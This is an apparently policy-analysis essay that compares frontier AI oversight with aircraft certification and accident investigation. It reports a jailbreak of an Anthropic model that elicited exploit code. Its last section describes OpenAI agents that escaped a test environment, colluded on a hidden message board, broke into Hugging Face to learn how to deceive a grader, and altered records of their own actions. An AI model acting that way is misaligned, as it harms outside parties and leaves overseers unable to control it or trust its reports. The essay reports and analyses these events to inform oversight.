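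Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and relies on developers' cooperation. The order deals with cyber abilities, so a model dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology might not count as covered. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* asks what makes a model covered. It warns that a threshold based on computing power would miss models that gain new abilities from further training that takes little computing power, and that a classified test of abilities would need other checks alongside it.

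### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the government showed it could stop a model anyway. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

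The trigger was a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and in one case write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports that Sacks, giving the government's case, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model.

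Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The company tried the same tasks on older and weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. If the result is right, the government stopped one product over a capability that products still on sale also had.

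The government lifted the order in stages. In a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

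By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's technical staff thought well of the safeguards in place when the department acted.

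Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

Commerce did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the department privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters fairly often for chip sales to China, but never so broadly.

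Rozenshtein finds this basis plausible but doubtful in some applications. A model's weights fit the legal idea of controlled technology, but ordinary users never receive them because the model runs on the company's servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American software over the internet. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it. No court ruled on the question because the dispute ended in under three weeks.

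### Whether a power to stop a model is certification

The withdrawal affected OpenAI too. On 26 June the company announced GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned. The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later. OpenAI had agreed to wait, but it did so just after the government had shut down a competitor's models.

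In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the liberal think tank Center for American Progress in August 2026, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing. He writes that the president now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. Export controls remain an implicit threat against any developer that declines to cooperate. Conner (2026) keeps this description in *The Many Open Questions*, a later analysis for the legal site Lawfare, and points out that the public still does not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

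The GPT-5.6 launch is the best evidence for Conner's view, because the developer finished the model, waited for officials and released it when they agreed, as if it needed a licence. The evidence for a settled system is thinner, consisting of one forced withdrawal and one delayed launch, both before the framework was finished. Secrecy makes it hard to know what has happened since.

Even if Conner is right about licensing, that would not mean the government certifies models. An FAA type certificate shows airlines and passengers that a design met public rules set in advance, but the clearance of GPT-5.6 showed the public only that officials no longer objected. After the withdrawal, Anthropic wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

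The order against Anthropic looks more like a grounding. Like the FAA when it grounded the 737 MAX, Commerce acted on new evidence about a product already in use. But the FAA acted openly, under an aviation safety statute, and later published the changes Boeing had to make before the plane could fly again. Commerce acted privately, under a trade law, and based its order on users' nationality. The United States therefore has something like the power to ground a model, but does not do the certification work that would help it decide when to use that power.

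Critics of the withdrawal mostly object to the missing standards and accept that a government may need to stop a model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" of licensing. Rozenshtein criticizes the "standardless export letter" and wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Conner would allow temporary restrictions if the government had to disclose them and courts could review them. Congress has begun to consider bills on the subject, including the FRONTIER Act. Amodei had argued that same month that the government should have the power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

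Favouritism is a serious worry here. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell a safety decision from a punishment. Critics who accused the FAA of being too close to Boeing could compare its decisions with its rules.

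The withdrawal also changes the comparison with Boeing. The FAA relied too heavily on Boeing, but AI had no equivalent problem while no official had any say over releases. Now some officials do, and they could come to depend on developers' own tests as the FAA depended on Boeing's. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether this has already happened. In June, the crucial information came from Amazon, which had checked by chance.

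### Liability as a substitute

Negligence law could give voluntary promises some force even without a regulator. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. Courts often judge what care was reasonable by looking at what careful firms in the same industry do. If most leading developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, a developer that skips the tests and causes harm will find it harder to defend itself. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a RAND Corporation report by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, warned that developers who neglect the industry's leading safety practices risk substantial liability.

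Courts can also require more precautions than an industry usually takes. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned their crews about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The court held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer could therefore be held liable even if it fully followed its own framework.

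Lawsuits have several weaknesses as a replacement for certification. A court acts after the harm, often years later, and only if someone can show who caused it. A company's written policy can also be used against it, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the policy vague. Many courts treat a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care without holding the company to them, so a strict promise may have less legal weight than it seems to.

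Boeing's case suggests both the strength and the limits of liability. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States, based on what its pilots had told the FAA about MCAS. That was around 200 times its 2015 settlement with the agency. Boeing must have known that a crash would be ruinously expensive, but it still did not correct MCAS in time.

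On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case reaches judgment, the court may have to say what adequate safeguards would have been. That would give developers a public standard that none of them wrote, but it could take years, and a judge would be basing it on one incident.

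### Where each instrument fits

Only the EU's rules come close to an arrangement used in aviation or car safety law. The others either let the company set the standard or give the government a power without a published standard.

| Instrument | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a release | Cost of a breach | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework alone | Company | Company, or assessors it invites | Company | Reputation | Voluntary commitment |
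| White House Accord | Company, within four agreed layers | Internal team, hired auditor, board committee | Company | No penalty | Voluntary commitment |
| SB 53, and RAISE from January 2027 | Company, on subjects the law lists | Company; state officials receive reports | Company | Up to $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Between voluntary commitment and self-certification |
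| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | EU, though the company defines acceptable risk | Company, then the AI Office | Commission, usually after release | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Self-certification |
| June 2026 order | Government, in secret | NSA and other agencies, if the developer takes part | Nobody, under the order itself | No penalty in the order | Voluntary commitment, at least in form |
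| Export controls | No published standard | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Penalties under export law | None of the four; resembles a grounding |
| Liability | Courts, after the harm | Courts | Courts, in some cases | Damages or other court orders | None of the four |

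## Defined hazards and AI capability thresholds

Before the FAA could approve the 737 MAX, Boeing had to assign MCAS's possible failures to standard severity classes, each with a limit on how often such a failure could happen, and it chose too mild a class. AI developers have no public scale of this kind, and they largely decide for themselves which abilities make a model dangerous and what evidence would show that a model has them.

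### How aviation ranks failures

Section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness standards covers the systems on an airliner. Its current text, in force since September 2024, is in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The section regulates "failure conditions", meaning effects on the aircraft and the people aboard, whatever faults produce them. The worse the effect, the rarer it must be. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning it is not expected to happen even once in the working lives of all the aircraft of that type, and it must not result from a single failure.

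The numbers come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance that accompanies the rule. The right-hand column below applies the guidance's limits to a fleet that flies ten million hours a year.

| Class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Failures a year at that limit, from one failure condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
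| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 |

At the limit of one in a billion per flight hour, a catastrophic failure condition would occur on average 0.01 times a year over ten million annual flight hours, or once a century. But an airliner has many failure conditions, and the limit applies to each one separately.

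The one-in-a-billion figure began as a rough estimate. When British regulators certified Concorde, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, which limited each to one per billion hours. If an aircraft did have a hundred, each at its limit, the fleet in the table would average one catastrophe a year. The FAA stresses that these values are not its goals for accident rates. A manufacturer also cannot rely on a favorable calculation if experience shows that the failure does occur.

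A manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment. Its engineers list what each system does, ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly, and classify the effect by severity. The class determines the probability target and how thorough the later analysis must be. For the most severe classes, the engineers usually trace the failure condition back to the component faults that could cause it and combine the probabilities of those faults. An error in the initial assessment therefore affects every later step.

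The method's weak point is its treatment of the crew. The FAA's guidance treats the probability of pilot error as something engineers cannot yet calculate. If pilots would recognise a problem, and correcting it would not overload them, engineers may assume that the pilots will correct it, so the calculation includes no chance that they fail to.

### How Boeing classified MCAS

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US transport accident investigator, reviewed Boeing's safety analysis while the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations were still under way. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not and pushed the nose down as far as it could, and had classified this as "major" for normal flight. A major failure is allowed to happen ten thousand times as often as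 a catastrophic one.

Boeing classed an MCAS failure in more extreme flight conditions as "hazardous", with a target probability of at most one in ten million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) questions how the company met that target. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by one in a thousand because aircraft seldom fly in those conditions, so the failure itself could be as likely as about one in ten thousand. The panel thought the FAA had intended the one-in-a-thousand figure for choosing flight tests, not for meeting safety targets.

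The "major" classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily notice the unwanted movement, overcome it with the ordinary controls and promptly retrim the aircraft. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and these assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance.

The usual allowance gave pilots one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS turned the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move a little over one degree, which Boeing expected a pilot to manage without trouble. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported these times. The three-second allowance dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected something to go wrong.

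Boeing checked its hazard classification in a simulator, but the test was easier than the real emergency because the test pilots had only one problem to diagnose. The company made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, without simulating the faulty sensor that could cause this movement. On the accident flights, the bad sensor data also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had to diagnose several problems at once.

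Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. The Asterisk's *The MCAS safety analysis*, an online investigation that draws on reporting by *The Seattle Times*, gives the original limit as 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, at high speed only. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended MCAS to low speeds. The larger figure fits the flight recorder data in the official reports, which show MCAS moving the stabiliser for nine or ten seconds at a time. At 0.27 degrees per second, that is roughly 2.5 degrees.

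This change made the pilots' reaction time far more important. At the same speed of movement, the original MCAS would have reached its limit in just over two seconds, before Boeing expected a pilot to respond. The new version could continue for five seconds after the pilot was assumed to respond. If the pilot corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a false reading, MCAS started again five seconds later. The Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond in 2012 would have responded only after the full movement had finished.

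According to the NTSB, Boeing's pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the company made MCAS stronger, and Boeing kept its original classification. That classification was wrong, and documents intended for the FAA still described a more limited system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe MCAS at low speed. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to affect the design, and important assumptions remained in Boeing's internal documents.

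The classification also helped Boeing justify relying on one sensor. The Asterisk writes that the regulations forbid this for a hazardous failure, but the current rule bans single failures only where the result would be catastrophic. The older guidance that Boeing used, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), was broader, advising that a single failure should not "significantly reduce the capability of the airplane" or the crew's ability to cope. A critic could therefore have objected to the single sensor even under Boeing's classification, but the design would have been very hard to defend if Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic.

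Boeing's classification of the fault as "major" was wrong even on the reading most favorable to the company. The fault was survivable, since a different crew met it in the same aircraft on the flight before the Lion Air crash, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. But the definition of "hazardous" includes a workload so heavy that the crew "cannot be relied upon" to do its job accurately, and two of the three crews that met the fault lost their aircraft.

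Anyone with the definitions and the flight data can make that argument. The NTSB made a similar one within a year of the first crash, when it reported that the pilots' responses on all three flights did not match Boeing's assumptions. The definitions made it possible to say exactly what Boeing had got wrong, but too late to save the passengers, because most of the data that exposed the error came from the crashes.

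### Capability thresholds at three AI developers

Aviation engineers define hazards by what happens when a system fails, whereas AI safety frameworks mostly set thresholds by what a model can do when it works. Biological weapons are the easiest danger to compare across the frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for a model's ability to help with them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known types of these weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns novel weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes. Anthropic's evidence includes automated tests, experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, and trials that compare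 people working with and without it. The company's leadership makes the final judgement.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set a "High" threshold for models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the novice could get with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and experts study the model more closely where needed. OpenAI's leadership then decides after an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation.

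Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the first level for weapons of mass destruction if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company judges this against scenarios prepared in advance. It also sets lower alert thresholds so that test results can give warning before a model reaches the level. Google's internal governance bodies decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

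These thresholds address much the same hazard, but a model could cross one and not another because they differ in whom the model helps, how much harm would follow and what the help is compared with. OpenAI's use of a fixed date for that comparison is a sensible precaution. If a developer compared each new model with the tools already on sale, each might look like a small advance, even if the models had become dangerous over time.

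Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" make AI capability thresholds vague. The FAA's definition of a major failure also takes judgement to apply, because it refers to a "significant reduction in safety margins". But the FAA's definition comes with a probability target and applies to every manufacturer, so Boeing could not replace it with its own, even though it could misjudge whether a particular reduction was significant.

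Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, for non-novel weapons, in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

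Deciding that a model has reached a threshold requires a different kind of proof from deciding that it has not. A developer can cautiously treat a model as having reached a threshold because the developer can no longer rule this out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. If that decision is wrong, the main result is unnecessary safeguards. To conclude that a model has not reached a threshold, the developer must trust that its tests would have revealed the ability. A poor score proves little if the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do. Tests can also be too easy, in which case a good score proves little about real weapons work.

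An outsider would have trouble proving the November decision wrong. Anthropic published the threshold and its test results, but no public rule defines how much help is "significant" or which score would show it. Unless an attack occurred, the disagreement would probably remain one between experts. Critics of MCAS, by contrast, could check Boeing's classification against a public definition and three recorded flights.

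### How the law defines catastrophe

California's SB 53 sets one harm threshold that developers did not choose. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several listed kinds of model behavior, such as helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

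The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, uses the same figures and similar routes. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 had set a higher figure of 100 for deaths and injuries. The EU's definition of systemic risk does not include a number.

For an airliner, two deaths are enough to make a failure catastrophic. An AI incident that killed 40 people and did little damage to property would fall below the American thresholds. So would a thousand deaths in separate incidents, even if the same model had clearly contributed to each. The thresholds are high because these laws deal with extreme risks and leave ordinary harms to other law. But "catastrophic" covers much less in AI law than in aviation, so a developer that reports no catastrophic risk has not shown that its model is safe in the way an airliner is.

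Once Boeing's engineers classify a failure as catastrophic, they know how rare it must be. SB 53 sets no maximum probability for a catastrophic risk and leaves the thresholds to each developer's own framework. The FRONTIER Act would add a test of acceptable risk, based on whether a model's benefits outweigh its dangers, but would not set a maximum failure rate.

The bill also shows how hard it is to set a baseline. It counts a model's help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". As more models become public, more of this help might too, and developers could argue that their own models add nothing. A separate clause partly guards against this by excluding information available elsewhere only if the other source is not itself a general-purpose AI model.

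### Why AI models have no comparable failure rate

To calculate how often an aircraft part fails, engineers need to know its purpose, its operating conditions and how long it will be in use. None of these is settled for a general-purpose AI model.

An aircraft sensor that reports the wrong angle has failed, but whether an AI model has failed depends partly on who is asking and what they do next, which the developer often cannot see. A model that gives accurate instructions for making a toxin may have done what its user wanted, and the same explanation of how a virus spreads could help a vaccine researcher or an attacker.

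The operating conditions of an AI model are just as hard to define in advance. Boeing knows the speeds and altitudes at which its aircraft will fly, but an AI model's customers may connect it to software, laboratory equipment or other models in ways the developer never tested. Some users also look for ways around the safeguards. Engineers can often treat the failures of separate sensors as independent and multiply their probabilities. They can't treat jailbreaks this way, because a person who finds one can repeat it at will and teach it to others.

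AI has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour for measuring failure rates. A request may be anything from a spelling question to a task that an agent works on for days. The same record can look excellent or terrible depending on the unit chosen. For example, if a service handled a billion requests a day, a rate of one dangerous failure per billion requests would mean about one such failure every day.

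Developers can measure narrower rates. For example, Anthropic has measured how often its new classifier blocks Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5. This figure is useful, but it covers only one known attack. Turning it into a probability of catastrophe would require estimates of how many people would try, which other techniques they would find and whether they could carry out the rest of the plan.

Aviation certification does not rely on failure rates for everything either. Besides pilots' errors, the FAA makes an exception for some emergency evacuation equipment, because evacuations vary too much to calculate the probability of failure. It requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. For complex software, which cannot be tested in every possible state, it accepts a disciplined process in which engineers define what the software must do and check the design against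 that definition. The process is stricter for software whose failure could have worse effects.

The lack of a failure rate is a weak reason to have no outside standard. A regulator could require certain safeguards on any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, even if nobody can say how likely an attack is. It would still have to decide what counts as substantial help, which developers currently decide themselves.

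### Who can move a threshold

Capability thresholds are a reasonable starting point. No developer has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks to learn from, and researchers cannot trace a dangerous ability to a faulty component as engineers trace a failure to a sensor, but they can test what a model can do before it causes harm. Aviation's best-known limit came from a rough guess about Concorde, so it would be unreasonable to demand precise limits from frameworks that are about three years old.

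*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate frontier AI with a version of the FAA's type certificate, supports this view indirectly. A regulator would write a list of requirements for each model, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met every one. Two of the five major challenges the proposal names are writing a complete and specific list and designing experiments that reliably test each item. It recommends starting on these two early. That work can draw on the thresholds and tests that companies have developed.

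British regulators guessed at the threshold for Concorde, and the manufacturers had to meet it. An AI developer chooses its own threshold and can change it when a model comes close. It can also keep the threshold as written but require stronger evidence that a model has crossed it, which outsiders would find harder to notice.

Developers have already changed which dangers they track. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework covers, saying it would handle persuasion through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. After these changes, of the two frameworks, only Google DeepMind's called for formal testing of this danger.

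The FAA's rules also change, but slowly and in public. An advisory group began work on revising section 25.1309 in 1996. European regulators adopted its recommendations in 2003, but the FAA did not publish a proposal until 2022 or a final rule until 2024. In the meantime, Boeing certified the MAX under guidance from 1988, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review described as "geriatric". That process would be too slow for AI, where a threshold may need revision within months. Developers need some freedom to fix thresholds that turn out to be wrong, but that does not mean they alone should approve the changes.

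California already requires large developers to publish their reasons for any material change to their safety frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act would extend that duty nationwide. It would also have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them every year. Developers would still identify their own thresholds, but officials could set minimum standards for them, and a company would have to persuade someone outside it before going below those standards.

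## Accident investigation with and without legal powers

The flight data that exposed Boeing's misjudgement of MCAS reached the public because accident investigators had a legal right to collect it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no public body had the job of finding out why. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study part of the incident and agreed with them in advance which questions they would answer.

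### What an accident investigation board can do

Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974, partly so that the board could criticise the department's own agencies, such as the FAA. The board can investigate accidents, publish its findings and recommend changes, but it cannot write a safety rule, fine a company or ground an aircraft.

An airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of an accident, and of some lesser events such as a flight-control failure. It must then preserve the wreckage, the recorders and all related records until the board takes custody, and may disturb the wreckage only for a few reasons, such as rescuing survivors. Investigators can enter the site, inspect a company's files and test parts. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses, and a federal court can enforce its subpoenas. The board's investigation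 takes priority over those of other federal agencies unless the Attorney General decides that the crash may have been a crime.

The National Transportation Safety Board does not assign blame. Under federal rules, its investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no opposing parties, and a statute bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Lawyers can still use the underlying facts, but engineers and pilots have some reason to speak openly because the board's conclusions about their mistakes cannot go before a jury.

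The board cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations either. But the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, must answer each one in writing within 90 days and publicly give reasons for any refusal.

Most countries follow a similar model under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a treaty with 193 members. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. Its investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator and have unhampered access to the evidence. The countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft may each send a representative, who can comment on the draft report. Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a public final report within a year.

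### What investigators found on the 737 MAX

Indonesia led the inquiry into the Lion Air crash, and the NTSB took part because the aircraft was American-made. Divers recovered the flight data recorder from the Java Sea three days after the crash and the cockpit voice recorder in January 2019. The Indonesian investigators published their final report that October.

The investigators listed nine contributing factors. Several concerned Boeing, including its assumptions about pilots, its reliance on one sensor and the absence of MCAS from manuals and training. Others had little to do with certification. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the replacement sensor by about 21 degrees. The crew of the previous day's flight, who survived the same fault, had not recorded in the aircraft's log how serious it was.

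The investigators also checked what people told them. Lion Air's maintenance staff supplied photographs as proof that they had tested the sensor after fitting it, but the investigators found that some showed a different aircraft. They also found that 31 pages were missing from the aircraft's maintenance log for that month. An inquiry that had to accept the airline's evidence without checking it might have ruled out a maintenance error.

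In September 2019, before the Indonesian report came out, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, based on its own review of Boeing's safety analysis. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking account of every alert that might distract a crew during an emergency. It wanted other manufacturers to do the same wherever they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also called for better ways to test such assumptions before approval, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first. The limit that Congress put on delegation in December 2020 also addressed untested assumptions about how pilots would respond.

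Investigators with legal powers can still disagree. Ethiopia published its final report on the second crash in December 2022, almost four years after it happened. The NTSB complained that the Ethiopian investigators had left out its comments, and published them itself. It agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but thought the report paid too little attention to the crew's actions. It also attributed the false sensor reading to a collision with an object, probably a bird, rather than to an electrical fault. Outsiders could weigh the two accounts because Annex 13 had also given the Americans access to the evidence.

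### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

The AI incident began when OpenAI tested its agents' hacking ability on problems from a benchmark called ExploitGym, and some of the agents got out of the test environment. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the main attack on Hugging Face ran from 8 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, worried about its own data. On 20 July, after an internal alert, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it admitted this publicly the next day.

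OpenAI then investigated itself. It hired advisers including the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behavior.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist carried out the investigation. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of its computing services for free. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises, but invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate, for a total of six days.

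In that time, OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board the agents had used. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. They looked for ways to cheat, and began to work together once they found each other. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group.

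The inquiry also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked so that they could deceive it. They expected the grader to check how they had obtained their answers. The usual explanation, given in news reports, was that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's answers, but they could produce passing answers within hours of starting to cooperate. Better protection for the answers would therefore have left their main motive for the attack in place.

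### What the researchers could not examine

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the final week. The scope excluded the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards, which began in May, and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, any concealment, their cooperation and the influence of the benchmark. Six of these closely matched questions that METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the one about the benchmark. They deferred three other topics on METR's list: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded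 OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

The researchers could not run the internal model that had carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI told them its own staff could no longer use it either. The researchers also could not search the company's systems directly, but they could ask for more data and often got it.

The evidence also had gaps. OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which could have missed agents that cooperated in less obvious ways, though it later supplied a broader set. To test how complete the records were, the researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered the records of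 their own actions. The researchers found only small tests of such alterations, but could not rule out subtler ones.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. They found that it made errors and often accepted an agent's own account of what it was doing. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

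### The two kinds of inquiry compared

| | NTSB and Annex 13 | METR and Redwood inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the inquiry | The board, or the country where the aircraft crashed, opens it | OpenAI invited the researchers |
| Evidence | The operator must preserve it until investigators take custody | OpenAI chose what to hand over; the researchers could ask for more |
| Witnesses | The board can subpoena them | Nine OpenAI researchers agreed to talk |
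| Tests on the product | Investigators can examine and test aircraft and parts | The researchers could not use the main model |
| Scope | Any cause, including design and regulation | Seven agreed questions about the agents |
| Publication | Investigators decide, within rules on trade secrets and recordings | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| Use in damages suits | The law bars the NTSB's accident report | No special protection |
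| Recommendations | The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days | Nobody has to reply |

The limit on scope was probably the most harmful restriction for the public. An inquiry into the Lion Air crash on similar terms would have reconstructed the flight and explained what MCAS did, but could not have examined why Boeing thought pilots would cope or why the FAA accepted this. Those questions led to the NTSB's recommendations. In the AI case, the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of why its monitoring missed the attack for a week and whether its repairs will work. The company did admit that some early signs could have prompted a faster response.

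OpenAI's power to redact seems to have done less damage. Wijk and colleagues were free to describe the terms of their access, even if the company removed other material. They reported that OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it in the text. The cuts they noted included some details of how the internal model was trained and used.

The inquiry had some advantages over a crash investigation. It finished within seven weeks of the attack, whereas the Indonesian investigators took a year. The researchers could also read the reasoning the agents had written down, while a cockpit recorder captures only what pilots say aloud. METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent, and OpenAI was fairly generous for a company that had no obligation to give outsiders access.

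Still, other companies may not follow this example. Aviation law keeps the NTSB's report out of damages suits, but no such rule protects a company that opens its records to METR. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in. A developer's lawyers could reasonably advise against inviting researchers next time, or insist on narrower questions. The lawsuit may force OpenAI to produce more documents, but the state's lawyers will be looking for fault, and many such cases settle before the evidence becomes public.

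AI also has no legally required equivalent of a flight recorder. Aviation rules specify what an airliner's recorder must measure and require it to survive a crash. OpenAI's transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate them, and many transcripts were missing small pieces because the agents' working environments had restarted. A law creating an investigation board with subpoena power would therefore also need to specify what developers must log, because the board could not obtain records that never existed.

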